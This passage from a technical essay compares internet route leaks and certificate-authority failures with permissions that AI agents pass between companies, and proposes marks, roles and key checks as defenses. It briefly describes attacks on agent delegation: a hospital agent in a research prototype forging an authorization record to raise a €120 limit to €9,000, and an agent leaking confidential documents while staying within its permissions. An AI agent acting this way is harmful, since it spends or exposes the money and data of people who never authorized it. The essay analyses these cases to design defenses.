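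C's system checks B's signature, which is genuine, and accepts the tokens. C's planning agent can now read A's schedule and spend A's freight money. It sees that A is running short of a part, upgrades the delivery to express and charges A $400. The truck leaves before B's staff arrive in the morning. No one has broken into anything, and C's agent has stayed within the permissions it received.

Attenuation alone would not have caught this, because the authority reached the wrong company without growing. C received the same $500 limit that B had. A check on the path alone can miss authority that grows. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a medical reimbursement system in which a claim passed from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's. They tried 15 kinds of tampering, and their checks rejected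 14. In the other case, they added permission to approve reimbursements to the authority that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path check accepted this because it verified only that the right parties appeared in the right order. C would need to check both the size of the authority and who was allowed to receive it.

A separate test comes closer to the third prediction. Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent the secret key that protected the record of what the patient's side had authorized. The agent raised the limit in that record from €120 to €9,000, produced a new, valid code for it, and then signed the request with its own genuine key. The insurer's agent accepted everything. Verizon had barely checked what Allegheny sent, whereas the insurer's agent ran a series of checks. Those checks could show only that someone with the key had written the record,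 not that the patient's side had authorized €9,000.

The researchers devised these attacks themselves and ran them on a prototype with synthetic data. The scope test covered one check in isolation, and an outsider without the key could not have used that attack against the full system. The results show that such errors can get through, but not how often organizations will make them.

### Where the comparison holds

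The first three predictions still hold as inferences because they depend only on independent organizations each applying their own rules to what a trusted neighbor sends. This is true of A, B and C as well as of internet networks.

Sideways passing may be even harder to spot with agents. Anyone who knows the business relationships along a path can check whether it breaks the valley-free rule. Permissions have no such general pattern, because whether C should receive a permission depends on what the permission is for. The closest equivalent is least privilege, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would apply whenever an agent delegates part of its task. C can't tell whether B has followed it unless C knows both the task and what A originally granted.

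A leaked permission can also do more than a leaked route, which only redirects traffic. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. It can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. If C's agent already writes to other manufacturers about their deliveries, access to A's production schedule could be enough for A's plans to reach a competitor.

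The fourth prediction holds only in a weaker form. BGP is designed to spread announcements, so Verizon's neighbors automatically passed the 2019 routes to their own neighbors. But organizations usually grant a permission to one party for one job, and C has no reason to send A's token to every company it knows. Automation could still apply one bad rule to hundreds of permissions, as B's did overnight, but the damage would probably stay closer to its source than in a route leak.

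The largest difference is who can see the mistake. Toonk posted the path of the 2019 leak less than two hours after it ended, and Levy's account includes the commands needed to repeat the analysis. In May 2025, APNIC traced a leak of about 4,600 routes to the American provider Cox using a log of announcements received in another network. Public data has gaps. Levy's archive had no direct feed from Verizon. Herdes found eleven leaks by Venezuela's state-run internet provider in about a month, one of them shortly before the US military strikes there, but could say only that loose export policies were the likely cause. Even so, outsiders could see which networks the routes had passed through.

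No public archive records that B gave C a token, and A's own records stop at the permission it gave B. Reid and colleagues warn that an error can spread from one organization's agent into another's systems along a route that the second organization can neither see nor control. Reece found that hosts have no widely deployed way to trace such a chain, and *AI Identity* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that if someone steals the receiving side's key, even a signed record doesn't prove that the party it names as the source approved the handover, if that key is the only one used to sign it. A might first learn of the mistake from the $400 charge, and smaller misuses could go unnoticed for much longer.

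Recovery also differs, although leaks can take much longer to undo than the 25 minutes in Miami. The Cox leak lasted several hours. In the February outage, Cloudflare took more than four hours after stopping the faulty program to restore the last customers' settings. Some routers also miss a withdrawal and keep using a dead route. *Hunting stuck routes with the BGP Clock* (Chariton, 2026) reports evidence of such stuck routes hundreds of times a day, some lasting for months.

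Still, traffic generally returns to its normal path once the bad route is gone, and most programs resend what they lost. The main exception is data that someone copied on the way. With agents, effects that can't be undone could be common. B can cancel every token it issued that night, but A will still have paid for express delivery, and anyone at C who read A's schedule will still know what is in it.

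## Would the defenses against route leaks work for agents?

Network operators have developed three main defenses against routing mistakes. Route-origin validation checks who may announce a block of addresses, BGP Roles limit where a route may go next, and ASPA checks whether its path so far is plausible. All three had to be useful before everyone adopted them, and a defense for permissions that pass between companies would have to be as well.

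### Who may announce an address

Under route-origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce the block and the smallest pieces of it that network may announce. These records are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose trust anchors are the five regional registries that allocate addresses. Other networks compare incoming routes with the records and can drop any that conflict.

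The two /21s of June 2019 would have failed this check if Cloudflare's record had allowed nothing smaller than its /20. The routes that Cloudflare leaked in January 2026 would have passed, because Meta was the origin of Meta's addresses. The closest equivalent for agents is checking A's signature on a grant. This likewise shows where the authority came from, but not whether it should have reached C.

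Martínez points out in *An Introduction to ASPA* (2026) that publishing a record protects the publisher's addresses, while checking other networks' records protects the network that checks. Coverage by published records rose from 54 to 70 percent of routes in a year, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). Checking seems to lag. Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which only 12.3 percent had full protection. That figure may be out of date, because Clark, Testart and colleagues give the same one in *A path forward* (2024) for measurements that ended in September 2023.

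### Which way a route may travel

*Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, by Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, is the standard that defines BGP Roles (RFC 9234). Roles are meant to replace rules that each operator configures by hand. When two routers connect, each declares its network's role. Only five combinations are valid: provider with customer, route server with client, the reverse of each, and peer with peer. A route server passes routes among the members of an internet exchange. If one side declares "customer" and the other "peer", the connection fails, so the operators discover the disagreement before it can cause a leak. If only one side declares a role, the connection normally goes ahead, and that side still applies its own role.

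The roles determine how routers use a mark called "Only to Customer" (OTC), which contains a network's number. For these rules, a route server counts as a provider and its clients as customers. A router sets the mark in two cases:

- Before it sends an unmarked route to a customer or peer, it adds its own network's number.
- When it receives an unmarked route from a provider or peer, it adds that neighbor's number.

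It then applies three checks:

- It never sends a marked route to a provider or peer.
- It rejects a marked route that arrives from a customer.
- It rejects a marked route from a peer unless the mark contains that peer's own number. Any other number means that the route had already gone sideways or down before the peer received it.

If the networks in the 2019 leak had used these rules, DQE would have sent the route to its customer, Allegheny, with a mark on it. Allegheny's router would not have passed it on to Verizon, because the rules forbid sending marked routes to a provider. If Allegheny's router hadn't followed the standard and had sent it anyway, Verizon's router would have rejected it as a marked route from a customer.

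RFC 9234 also forbids giving operators a way to modify these procedures. This would have helped Cloudflare in January 2026, when its automation deleted a condition from an export policy. The routes from Meta would have carried the mark, and Cloudflare's routers would not have sent them to Lumen, regardless of the export policy.

### How many networks use the mark

In *BGP Role model*, Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang measured adoption from inside Cloudflare's network in mid-2026. Either the sender or the receiver may have added a mark that appears in public routing archives, so they instead examined three months of routes that Cloudflare received directly from its neighbors, before its own routers could add anything. They found 67 networks that set the mark. Many were route servers or individually owned networks, perhaps because both tend to run open-source software, which gained the feature early.

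They also tested whether the mark stays on a route as it passes between networks. They announced one IPv4 and one IPv6 block from all of Cloudflare's locations with the mark attached. They later withdrew both blocks, which revealed more paths as routers tried alternatives. The mark was missing from 33.1 percent of the IPv4 paths and 17 percent of the IPv6 paths.

The researchers identified 15 networks that removed the mark. Two of these, the large carriers GTT and Arelion (formerly Telia), appeared in 96.6 percent of the IPv4 paths without the mark. Both confirmed that they removed it as a precaution after malformed fields had disrupted routers in earlier incidents. Arelion began to preserve the mark soon after Cloudflare contacted it, but GTT was still removing it when the study came out.

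Operators have some reason to discard unfamiliar fields. Servillo and colleagues report that in May 2025 a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a route with a corrupted optional field. Some routers discarded the field, as they should. Juniper routers passed it on intact, and Arista routers reset their connections. More than 150,000 routing updates followed within ten seconds. Discarding unfamiliar fields avoids such trouble, but it also removes safeguards that other networks rely on.

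### Judging the path

Under ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization), each network publishes a signed list of its providers in the RPKI. Any other network can use these lists to judge a path, so ASPA doesn't depend on a mark that others must preserve.

Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn the valley-free rule (up to providers, across at most once, then down to customers) into a count. Take a path of *N* networks. Counting from the origin, let *u* be the number of networks in the longest stretch that could be all climbing. Counting back from the neighbor that sent the route, let *d* be the number in the longest stretch that could be all descending. With at most one sideways step between them, the two stretches of a legitimate path include every network, so the path is invalid if

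```
u + d < N
```

If the route came from a customer or peer, the whole path should climb, so *d* is set to 0. If a network has published no list, that doesn't count against the route. When the missing lists could change the answer, the result is "unknown", and the draft recommends treating the route like a valid one.

In June 2019, Verizon's customer Allegheny sent it a route whose path contained four networks, Cloudflare, Level 3, DQE and Allegheny. Level 3 was large enough to have no providers, and it could have published a list saying so. The climb would then have stopped at Level 3, giving *u* = 2, and Verizon could have rejected the route using that one list. A customer of Verizon's would have seen a path of five networks, with Verizon as the fifth, and would have needed Verizon's list too. The two lists together give *u* = 2 and *d* = 1, so the path is invalid. If Verizon's list were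 missing, *d* could be as high as 4 and the result would be unknown.

ASPA was still a draft in November 2026, but the number of networks publishing a list of their providers was growing fast. A post on the NANOG mailing list for network operators (2026) counted 556 networks with a list, up from 87 a year earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted 4,136 on November 16, which is between 5 and 6 percent of the roughly 75,000 networks on the internet. Seventy of these networks declare that they have no providers. APNIC (2026) reported in July that three of the five registries accepted the lists and that all five should do so by the end of the year. However, few networks use the lists to check routes yet, and Martínez expected in September that the vast majority of paths would come out as unknown.

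ASPA also can't stop a network from starting a leak itself, which is one reason Azimov and colleagues recommend using the OTC mark alongside it. With enough adoption, the three defenses would have done the following in the two leaks:

| Defense | June 2019 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin validation | Caught, if the record allowed nothing smaller than a /20 | Missed |
| Roles and OTC | Stopped at Allegheny or Verizon | Stopped at Cloudflare or Lumen |
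| ASPA | Stopped at Verizon | Stopped at Lumen, if Meta had published a list |

Adoption by a few large networks might be enough to limit most leaks. Servillo and colleagues cite estimates that deploying ASPA at well-chosen networks could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96 percent, and that deploying OTC at well-connected ones could suppress over 98 percent of leaks that travel several steps. These are projections, because neither defense is yet used widely enough for anyone to measure its effect.

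### A mark for agents' permissions

Permissions have no "up" or "down", so A has to specify how far each one may be passed on. An equivalent of BGP Roles and OTC for A, B and C could have three parts.

**A declared relationship.** Before A's server issues B any permission, each company's server declares their relationship. A's server lists B as a parts supplier, and B's lists A as a parts customer. If B's server lists A as a freight client, the connection fails until someone resolves the mismatch. B's and C's servers likewise declare each other carrier and shipper, with B's listing C as the carrier.

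**A mark on each permission.** A's server adds a line that limits who may receive it:

```
read production schedule         may go to: B only
spend up to $500 on freight      may go to: B only
see delivery address and date    may go to: B, and carriers B books
```

If A leaves the line out, B's system adds "B only" on arrival, just as a router adds a missing OTC mark.

**B and C both check the mark.** B's token software won't pass a permission to anyone the permission's mark doesn't cover, and C's system rejects any permission whose mark doesn't cover C. Neither check is part of the sharing rules that staff and cleanup programs can edit.

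Suppose B's cleanup program again deletes the list for the north warehouse, and B's sharing rule again covers every permission that A has granted. This time the schedule and the freight money are marked "B only", so B's software doesn't issue tokens for them. If B runs an old version that copies the marks but doesn't check them, it issues the tokens, but C's system rejects them and can alert B. In both cases, C still gets the delivery address and date, and A doesn't pay $400 for express delivery.

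This design is untested, and the experience with routing suggests three ways it could fail.

### Dishonest intermediaries

RFC 9234 notes that a network can deliberately remove the OTC mark and then leak the route. Intermediaries also alter routing information for commercial reasons. Cloudflare's *BGP ORIGIN attribute manipulation and its impact on the Internet* (2026) reports that transit providers rewrite a different field, ORIGIN, on nearly 70 percent of paths to attract more traffic.

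A can sign its mark together with the permission, which makes the mark harder to alter than OTC. But B could still leave out A's grant and send C its own token. To prevent this, C would have to refuse any token for a customer's data or money that arrived without the customer's signed grant. C would then need A's key to check the grant, so it makes sense to require the grant only when C has to use A's authority, and to let B book other deliveries in its own name.

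A could instead follow ASPA's approach and publish a signed list of the companies that may receive its permissions. B couldn't hide this list from C. But the list would show A's competitors whom it buys from and ships with, whereas networks reveal little by naming their providers because the paths are already public. A could reveal less by signing a statement that names only C and giving it to B to pass on, but A would then have to know about C in advance.

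Where the data is kept also matters. If the production schedule stays in A's own system, A can refuse every caller except B, even those to whom B has given tokens. If B keeps a copy, A can't control access to it. And no mark can stop an employee of B from reading the schedule and telling C what it contains. The ASPA draft has a similar gap, since a provider can send its own customers a doctored path. Azimov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the customer normally has a contract with the provider and can enforce it or leave. A would likewise have to rely on enforcing a contract with B or ending the relationship.

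### Relationships that don't fit a role

Five combinations of roles cover most connections between networks, but some pairs of networks have a mixed relationship. One network may be the other's provider for some addresses and its peer for the rest. RFC 9234 forbids declaring a role on such a connection and recommends splitting it into two connections, with one role on each.

Companies could do the same up to a point. If A also sells scrap metal to B, the two could set up a second connection, with separate credentials, on which A is the supplier. But even a single, clear role doesn't fully determine which permissions a partner needs. A "carrier" might need only an address, or it might also run A's warehouse and need the production schedule. With 20 permissions and six kinds of partner, there are 120 combinations to decide, and companies in another industry would decide them differently.

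The mark therefore has to be on the permission, and the role can only be a preliminary check. Starting from "B only" keeps the work manageable because A writes down only the exceptions. But A's staff can get an exception wrong, and B's software has no general rule to check it against. RFC 9234 has the same limitation when operators set policies for individual blocks of addresses, because the protocol can't check that those policies are right.

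### Systems that discard what they don't recognize

Companies' systems could lose a mark much as GTT and Arelion did. Under the JSON Web Token standard, software should by default ignore fields it doesn't understand. C's older booking system could therefore accept a permission marked "B only" and ignore the mark. If C then issued a new token to a subcontractor, it would probably leave the mark out.

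The alternative is to refuse anything unfamiliar, as Madhira's proposed standard does with constraints. The signature format that most JSON Web Tokens use lets the issuer list header fields that the recipient must understand or else reject the token. RFC 9234 includes a strict mode that rejects neighbors that declare no role, but it strongly discourages making this the default, because connections might then fail after a software update. A and B could be strict about money and confidential data and lenient about delivery dates, where a failed booking may do more harm than a leak.

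### Why adopt a defense that protects someone else?

If Allegheny had filtered its announcements in 2019, it would mainly have helped Cloudflare and other strangers. Servillo and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, since each network bears its own costs but shares the benefits. C would face a similar problem, because its check mainly protects A, which isn't its customer.

Some designs reduce the problem by giving early adopters a benefit of their own. If Verizon rejects a leak from a customer, it avoids carrying misdirected traffic. With ASPA, if one network publishes its list and another checks it, together they can catch many leaks even if the networks in the middle do nothing. Where that benefit is too small, operators have tried or proposed voluntary norms, zones of trust and pressure from purchasers.

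The main set of voluntary norms is Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which began in 2014. Internet providers that join agree to block incorrect announcements from their customers, publish the routes they intend to announce, and keep their contact details current. According to the Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026), membership has grown from 13 network operators to more than 1,300 participants, but monthly growth has flattened.

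*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent comparison of MANRS members with other networks of similar size. About 60 percent of small members had valid RPKI records for every route they announced, compared with 25 percent of small non-members. Large members also passed on fewer bad routes. Under 15 percent of the routes that the worst large member passed on from its customers broke the norms, compared with 41 percent for the worst large non-member.

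Over 83 percent of members fully met the filtering requirement, but networks with no customers' routes to filter inflate that figure. Of the 435 members that passed on customers' routes, 301 (69 percent) met it. None of the 24 large members did, though the researchers counted even a single bad route as a failure. Members may also have been more careful than other networks before they joined, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference MANRS made.

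Making an action optional seems to weaken it further. For internet providers, MANRS recommends blocking traffic with forged source addresses but does not require it. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that members were more likely than others to block this traffic. *Martians Among Us* (2025) reports that 359 member networks were observed carrying packets with bogus addresses in 2023, and that 124 of them were known not to follow the recommendation.

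MANRS sends members private reports on their failures and doesn't publish the details. When Du and colleagues contacted six organizations about specific bad routes, two found the cause and fixed it. Arelion's response to Cloudflare was similar. These few cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that some operators will fix a mistake that doesn't hurt them once someone shows them exactly where it is.

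**Zones of trust.** Clark and colleagues attribute MANRS's limited success to poor incentives, because a member's customers get no definite protection from its efforts. They propose a zone of trust, a connected group of networks that check routes at the group's outer edge. A member that has verified a customer's route tags it VERIFIED. Members remove the tag from routes that arrive from outside the zone, so outsiders can't forge it. They prefer tagged routes to untagged ones for the same block of addresses. Buying from a member therefore makes customers safer, and members can sell that protection.

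Auditors would compare what each member's neighbors received from it, and a member that broke the rules would lose the right to add the tag. The researchers calculate that a zone of about 600 well-chosen networks could cover over two-thirds of the networks on the internet, but nobody has built one. A member's own leak could spread through the zone with a VERIFIED tag, so the researchers would admit only operators with the skill to run the zone well.

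An industry group could run a similar zone for agents, in which members check outsiders' permissions at the edge and remove any tags outsiders have added. Auditing would be much harder without public archives, because auditors would need C's token records, which C may regard as confidential.

**Pressure from purchasers.** A paper from the organization that runs MANRS, summarized in APNIC's *Internet routing as supply chain risk* (2026), argues that providers won't invest enough in routing security unless business customers demand it. Most companies depend on a few providers, so they have some leverage, but they seldom use it. At its June 2026 meeting, MANRS acknowledged that routing rarely appears in companies' risk assessments or service agreements. It is developing requirements for purchasers but has no results yet to show whether they work. A purchaser may also struggle to confirm that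 a provider complies. SIDN Labs, the research team at the Dutch domain registry, found that some of MANRS's measurements can't establish with much confidence that a network filters bad routes.

Purchasers should have more influence over agents than Cloudflare had over the leak that hurt it, at least one step away. Cloudflare had no contract with Allegheny, whereas A pays B, and B pays C. A's contract could make B liable for any misuse of A's permissions, including by B's carriers. B would then have to cover the $400 and would have a reason to hire carriers that check marks. A small manufacturer might not get a large supplier to accept such a clause, but it could still ask for a test like Cloudflare's. A would grant a harmless dummy permission marked "B only", B would try to pass it on, and both companies would see whether C's system refuses it.

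## How does trust between federated organizations break down?

A mark that reads "B only" is worth no more than the signature on it. When B accepts a signed statement from A's server, or from an identity provider that A uses, B relies on four things:

- The issuer is honest and careful about what it signs.
- Nobody else can use the issuer's signing key.
- The issuer may speak for the company that the statement names.
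- Someone checks the statement properly and keeps a record of it.

Federations have broken down at each of these points while the signatures were genuine.

### An intruder inside the issuer

Websites prove their identity with certificates. A certificate authority checks who controls a web address and signs a certificate that ties the address to a key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and in 2011 they accepted certificates from nearly any authority on the list for nearly any address. DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, could therefore issue a certificate for google.com even if Google had not asked for one.

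*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the DigiNotar breach. An intruder entered the company's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1, and created the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a false certificate for Google's addresses. Someone posted that certificate publicly on August 28, after attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

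DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module that staff unlocked with smartcards. This didn't help, because an intruder who controlled a server could use any key that was already unlocked.

Investigators of the DigiNotar breach found 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. The intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs, so a false certificate might not appear in them. A false certificate might even have the same serial number and dates as a real one. All certificates from the affected authorities therefore had to be withdrawn, including those of innocent customers.

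If an intruder took over A's authorization server, B would likewise receive grants with A's real signature and could not tell them from the ones A intended. The damage should be narrower, since B would accept A's key only for A's orders. An identity provider that vouches for hundreds of companies is more like DigiNotar.

### A key accepted outside its own system

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group forged login tokens with a stolen key that Microsoft created in 2016.

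That key was for consumer accounts, and its tokens should never have opened an enterprise mailbox. But customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's signing keys, so Microsoft listed its consumer and enterprise keys together. It didn't adequately update its token-checking software to tell them apart. The mail system confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed the token, but not that the key was valid for State Department accounts.

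The key should also have been retired years earlier. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the manual process was linked to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. A correct check on the mail system would have prevented the thieves from reaching the State Department or any other enterprise customer.

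Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the review ended in March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had publicly named a probable cause, a file saved when a program crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it took six months to correct the statement. Until then, customers had reason to think Microsoft had found the cause.

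B could easily repeat the mistake in the mail system. Suppose it stores signing keys for 50 customers and has to choose between two rules:

```
unsafe:  accept if the signature matches any stored key
safer:   accept if the signature matches a key stored for
         the company named in the grant, and for this type of grant
```

Under the unsafe rule, one of A's competitors could sign an order in A's name. The type of grant matters because A may have separate keys for staff logins, software tests and purchases, and a key from the test system shouldn't be able to buy anything. B could also give each stored key an expiry date, so that a key A forgets to retire stops working. Replacing keys is also risky, as Microsoft's outage suggests, so B should accept both the old and new keys for a short period.

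### A token from another company's directory

The third failure, which a security researcher found in July 2025, didn't require a stolen key. It affected Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing companies' accounts and logins. Each customer has its own directory in Entra ID, but a token from one customer's directory could give access to another's. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's own services used "Actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with each other. A service put a signed Actor token inside an unsigned message that named the user and the directory. An old interface, Azure AD Graph, didn't properly check that the token came from the directory named in the message.

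Mollema discovered this when he changed the directory in a test message. He expected a refusal but got an error that the user didn't exist, which meant that the interface had accepted the token. With a valid user's identifier, he could read data in other test directories. An attacker could have used the same method to impersonate the top administrators of almost any company that used Entra ID.

Nobody could revoke the tokens during their 24-hour lifetime, and they bypassed the access rules that customers had set. An attack could also have spread between business partners, because companies often invite partners' staff into their directories as guests, and a guest's record contained the identifier needed to impersonate that person at their own company. Mollema tested the individual steps only in his own directories.

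The response went as follows:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 14 | Mollema reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| July 17 | Microsoft releases a fix worldwide |
| July 23 | Microsoft confirms that it has resolved the problem |
| August 6 | Microsoft further restricts who can obtain Actor tokens for the old interface |
| September 4 | Microsoft publishes the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 |
| September 17 | Mollema publishes the details |

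The official record, Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Microsoft found no sign of exploitation in its internal data. Practical 365 (2025), a site for administrators of Microsoft systems, questions how the company could know, since the tokens' use was not logged. Changes to a directory usually left a log entry, but they would have appeared to come from a real administrator. Someone who only read data would have left no trace in the customer's logs. No exploitation is known, but that is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw to read data.

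Matching each key to a company isn't always enough, because a large identity provider may sign tokens for many customers with the same key. B therefore also has to compare the company named in the signed part of the token with the company whose account the order would affect, and refuse the order if they differ. It should ignore any company name in an unsigned part. B has to apply this check to every way into the ordering system, including an old interface that it keeps running for two or three customers.

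### Records on both sides

Microsoft learned of the 2023 intrusion from a customer, the State Department. The department's security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which watched a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided this log only with a more expensive license. The alert had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the day after they noticed something odd. The Board recommended that cloud providers include basic security logs at no extra charge.

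Microsoft's identity system had not issued Storm-0558's tokens, so comparing the tokens in use with Microsoft's records of issued tokens might have exposed them. Each night, B could likewise send A a list of the grants it had accepted that day, and A could check for any it hadn't issued. Finding one would suggest that someone else has A's key.

An intruder inside A's server could defeat the comparison by making the server issue and log a false grant in the normal way, so A should also check its grants against its staff's purchase requests. A should keep the log on a separate machine that lets the issuing server add entries but not change them, because DigiNotar's logs became useless once an intruder could edit them.

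With a nightly comparison, B doesn't have to contact A before each order, but may find a bad order a day late. Checking with the issuer every time also leaves a record that can be useful as evidence. The estimate of 300,000 victims in Iran is based on the 298,140 different internet addresses that DigiNotar's server recorded when browsers checked with it that the Google certificate was still valid. If the browsers had checked only the signature, nobody could have counted the victims this way.

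Someone must then be able to warn the victims in a way they will believe. Don Bacon, a US congressman whose mail the group had read, thought Microsoft's email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. Some other victims mistook their notifications for spam. A and B could avoid this by exchanging their security staff's phone numbers when they exchange keys.

### The case for one large provider

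Microsoft fixed the Entra flaw for all its customers within three days of Mollema's report, without requiring them to install anything. If thousands of companies had run the same faulty software on their own servers, each would have had to update it, and the slow ones could have stayed exposed for months. A small manufacturer is also unlikely to protect a signing key better than a specialist.

However, the same arrangement let one missing check expose almost every customer at once. Customers couldn't protect themselves with stricter settings, because the tokens bypassed those settings. Microsoft's size didn't guarantee good practice. The Board found that Microsoft lacked security controls that other large cloud providers had, and it called the company's security culture inadequate.

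A is probably still better off with a large provider, as long as B does its own checks. The signed part of Mollema's token correctly named his own directory, so a simple comparison would have caught the token. If a provider signed a token naming the wrong company, that comparison wouldn't help, and B would depend on its order limits and on A's review of the nightly list.

It is harder to decide what to do about a provider that keeps making mistakes. Practical 365 considers leaving Entra ID unrealistic for most of its readers. Browser makers have faced a similar problem with certificate authorities and have expelled several.

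### How browsers expel an issuer

Browsers and certificate authorities form a kind of federation. Expelling an authority is much blunter than withdrawing a single certificate, because it affects every website the authority serves.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted certificate authorities within a week after the false Google certificate appeared. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had known about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were using them. Another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates that year but stayed on the list because it had contained the problem and reported it immediately. Treating the two cases differently gives issuers a reason to admit mistakes.

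Even in this emergency, dependence on DigiNotar slowed its removal. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services and at first believed they were safe, so Mozilla exempted them. Mozilla dropped the exemption a few days later, after the government changed its mind because of an audit. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for a week to give the government time to replace its certificates (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*).

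Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains that browsers could still accept DigiNotar certificates after its removal from the list, because other trusted authorities had signed some of them. Firefox therefore had to block DigiNotar explicitly.

**Symantec** was much harder to remove. In January 2017 a public post drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, which owned several of the oldest authorities. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) recounts that Symantec had let other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organizations. According to Google's messages, reproduced in Markham's *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017), the number of improperly issued certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as Google asked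 more questions.

Symantec had issued more than 30 percent of all certificates that were valid in January 2015. Google argued that rejecting them all at once would show people so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them, and that if only one browser did it, people would blame the browser. Google therefore phased them out, avoiding the end of the year, when many companies freeze changes to their systems. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting certificates issued before June 2016. It accepted the rest until that October. Symantec had been required to record these later certificates in public logs, which made them easier to check.

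Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) reports that well over 1 percent of the million most popular sites still used certificates that were about to stop working, although replacements were free, so Mozilla postponed the last stage of its distrust. Google (2018) let companies turn off Chrome's block on their own computers until January 2019. Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority.

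Google decided in 2024 to stop trusting the certificate authority Entrust, and Mozilla did the same a month later. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of broken rules and unmet promises, rather than a break-in or a single dramatic failure, and applies the test that an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, explains that Entrust had broken commitments from 2020 and then offered new ones that were not meaningfully different. Wilkinson (2024), writing for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, said the company was disappointed but understood "what led us here". Entrust sold its public certificate business the following January.

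Both browsers rejected only new Entrust certificates and let the old ones expire, which spared websites from replacing them early. Other software couldn't always make this distinction. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, points out that many programs copy Mozilla's list of authorities in a format that can't include a cut-off date. Most of the programs he surveyed would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject both old and new ones. An authority could also evade the cut-off by backdating new certificates, so Ayer considers the method suitable only for an authority that isn't immediately dangerous.

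| Issuer | What triggered removal | New certificates rejected | Old certificates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A break-in and an unknown number of false certificates | Within days | Within days, with some delay in the Netherlands |
| Symantec | At least 30,000 improper certificates, found from January 2017 | From December 2017 | April and October 2018 |
| Entrust | Six years of compliance failures, decision in June 2024 | From November 2024 | Never; the last expire by January 2026 |

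DigiNotar was both the smallest issuer and the most dangerous, so the table can't show how much of the difference in speed came from size. But Google and Mozilla both said they waited because websites depended on Symantec.

### What to agree before an issuer fails

Suppose 30 of B's 50 customers use the same identity provider for their agents, and B loses confidence in it. The browsers' gentlest method, rejecting new credentials but honoring old ones, would hardly help those customers. A web certificate could last 398 days in 2024, but an agent's access token may last ten minutes. All 30 companies' agents would stop ordering almost immediately, so B would be tempted to keep accepting the provider's credentials.

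B therefore needs a step between full trust and expulsion. Under Google's first proposal for Symantec, for example, Chrome would have accepted new Symantec certificates for at most nine months, to limit the harm from further mistakes. B could similarly cut the limit for agents that use the doubtful provider from $10,000 to $1,000, and have its staff call the customer about anything larger. An attack in progress, as at DigiNotar, would still require an immediate block.

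The contract, or the industry group's rules, should also say who can suspend or expel an issuer. One reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar announcement complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products, and that leaving it there would endanger far more people than removing it would harm. That is a good answer in an emergency, but a weaker one in a dispute about paperwork, especially if the members who vote on expulsion compete with the issuer. A group could let any host suspend an issuer immediately on its own systems, but require a hearing before the whole group expels it.

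The rules could cover four other points:

- **Reporting.** An issuer must tell hosts about a stolen key or false credential within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. Concealing one is grounds for expulsion.
- **Blocking.** Hosts put an expelled issuer on an explicit blocklist, so that it can't return through another issuer that vouches for it.
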